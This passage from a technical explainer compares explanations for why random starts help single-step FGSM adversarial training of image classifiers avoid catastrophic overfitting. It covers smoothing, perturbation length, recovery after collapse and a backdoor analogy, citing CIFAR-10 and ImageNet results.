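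Smoothing alone doesn't explain the earlier collapse in the experiment with two random perturbations, because a gradient computed at an independent random point is an equally valid estimate of the smoothed gradient. The distance between the point where the gradient is computed and the final perturbation may explain part of it. With a step of 8/255, using a fully independent point raises the root-mean-square distance from 6.5/255 to 8.0/255, the same as for zero-start FGSM.

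The theory of randomized smoothing also comes from convex problems, where an algorithm takes many steps and the errors of its random estimates average out. FGSM-RS takes one step with one estimate per image, on a non-convex loss. The smoothing is also unreliable in practice. When Chen and colleagues trained ten networks with FGSM-RS at the recommended step size and a piecewise learning rate, the best reached 46.30%, but many runs failed, which lowered the average to 42.11%.

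### A way back after a collapse

Li and colleagues say a random start helps the network recover from a collapse. After the collapse, the gradient at the original image no longer leads to perturbations that fool the network, so training with zero-start FGSM can't correct its weaknesses. The gradient at a random nearby point may still lead to such a perturbation, and training on it can restore robustness within a few batches.

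A random starting point does not always give a useful gradient, which would explain why FGSM-RS fails in long runs. Li and colleagues add that a network gets better at overfitting to the attack as training continues.

R+FGSM's success in attacking a network with masked gradients supports part of this explanation. Noise can evidently help an attack find harmful directions that are not apparent from the gradient at the original image.

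Li and colleagues tested their explanation by replacing the random start with brief PGD training after each collapse. The network still ended up robust, so recovering from collapse is enough to make single-step training work.

This does not show that random starts cause recovery in the same way, since ten-step PGD is a much stronger attack than FGSM-RS. A closer test would continue training a collapsed zero-start network from random starts, without PGD. Li and colleagues explain only the recovery, but the noise also seems to prevent collapses, which became much rarer when they put the random start back.

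### Can noise hide the label?

In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which an attacker adds a small pattern to training images so that the network learns to respond to it. They argue that FGSM perturbations contain a similar pattern for each class, and that a collapsed network relies on it. The idea resembles label leaking, which Kurakin and colleagues described in 2016.

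Zhao and colleagues' evidence for such class patterns is indirect. After a collapse, the perturbations for different classes became harder to tell apart, and the researchers concede that class patterns make up only a small part of the perturbations. The better evidence is that training stayed stable when they added a penalty for perturbations that resembled the average for their class. With this penalty, a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM-RS on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 16/255 finished with 14.76% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with zero without it.

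The study also suggests, by analogy with a related kind of attack, that a random start might help by partly hiding the label information in an FGSM perturbation. In that attack, attackers add small perturbations to a dataset so that networks learn those instead of the images' content. A ResNet-18 trained on such a dataset classified only 13.58% of clean images correctly, but adding uniform random noise to the training images raised this to 94.22%.

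Zhao and colleagues do not test this idea on FGSM-RS or compare FGSM-RS with zero-start training. At 16/255, the noise did not stop FGSM-RS from collapsing in epoch 13. FGSM-MEP, which starts from a running average of earlier perturbations, collapsed in epoch 12. The collapsed FGSM-RS network classified 83.16% of images correctly with only the random start added and 80.80% without it, so the noise alone hardly disturbed the network.

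### Which explanations are compatible?

Length, direction and smoothing all affect how accurately one gradient step predicts the change in the loss. A shorter perturbation reduces the error, a more random one avoids the directions in which the loss curves most, and smoothing reduces the curvature. All three could operate at once, and recovery is compatible with them because it matters only after the single step has stopped working. The corner experiments make it unlikely that variety is a separate cause.

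Chen and colleagues claim that their smoothing explanation is more general than the one based on perturbation length, because a nearly linear loss is also smooth. They also cite the success of a shorter step from a zero start, since a shorter step needs less smoothness, but that result fits both explanations equally well. The experiments without clipping do distinguish between the two, and they favour smoothing, because the perturbations became longer and training became more stable.

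The ImageNet run at a radius of 6/255 is the hardest result to reconcile with the length explanation. FGSM-RS collapsed after about three epochs, and zero-start FGSM did not. At the recommended step size, the root-mean-square entry of the perturbation would be 5.3/255 with the random start and 6/255 without it, so training failed with the shorter perturbations. The result is also hard to explain by variety, since random starts should only make the perturbations more varied.

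The failure is consistent with the smoothing explanation if the noise flattened the loss too little to offset the longer step, which would be 7.5/255 instead of 6/255. Nobody measured the curvature in that run, so this is only a possibility. The recovery explanation fits the failure more easily, because Li and colleagues expect random starts to fail some of the time, but for the same reason a single failure does little to support it. De Jorge and colleagues later saw the opposite result at the same radius, so both results may be due to chance.
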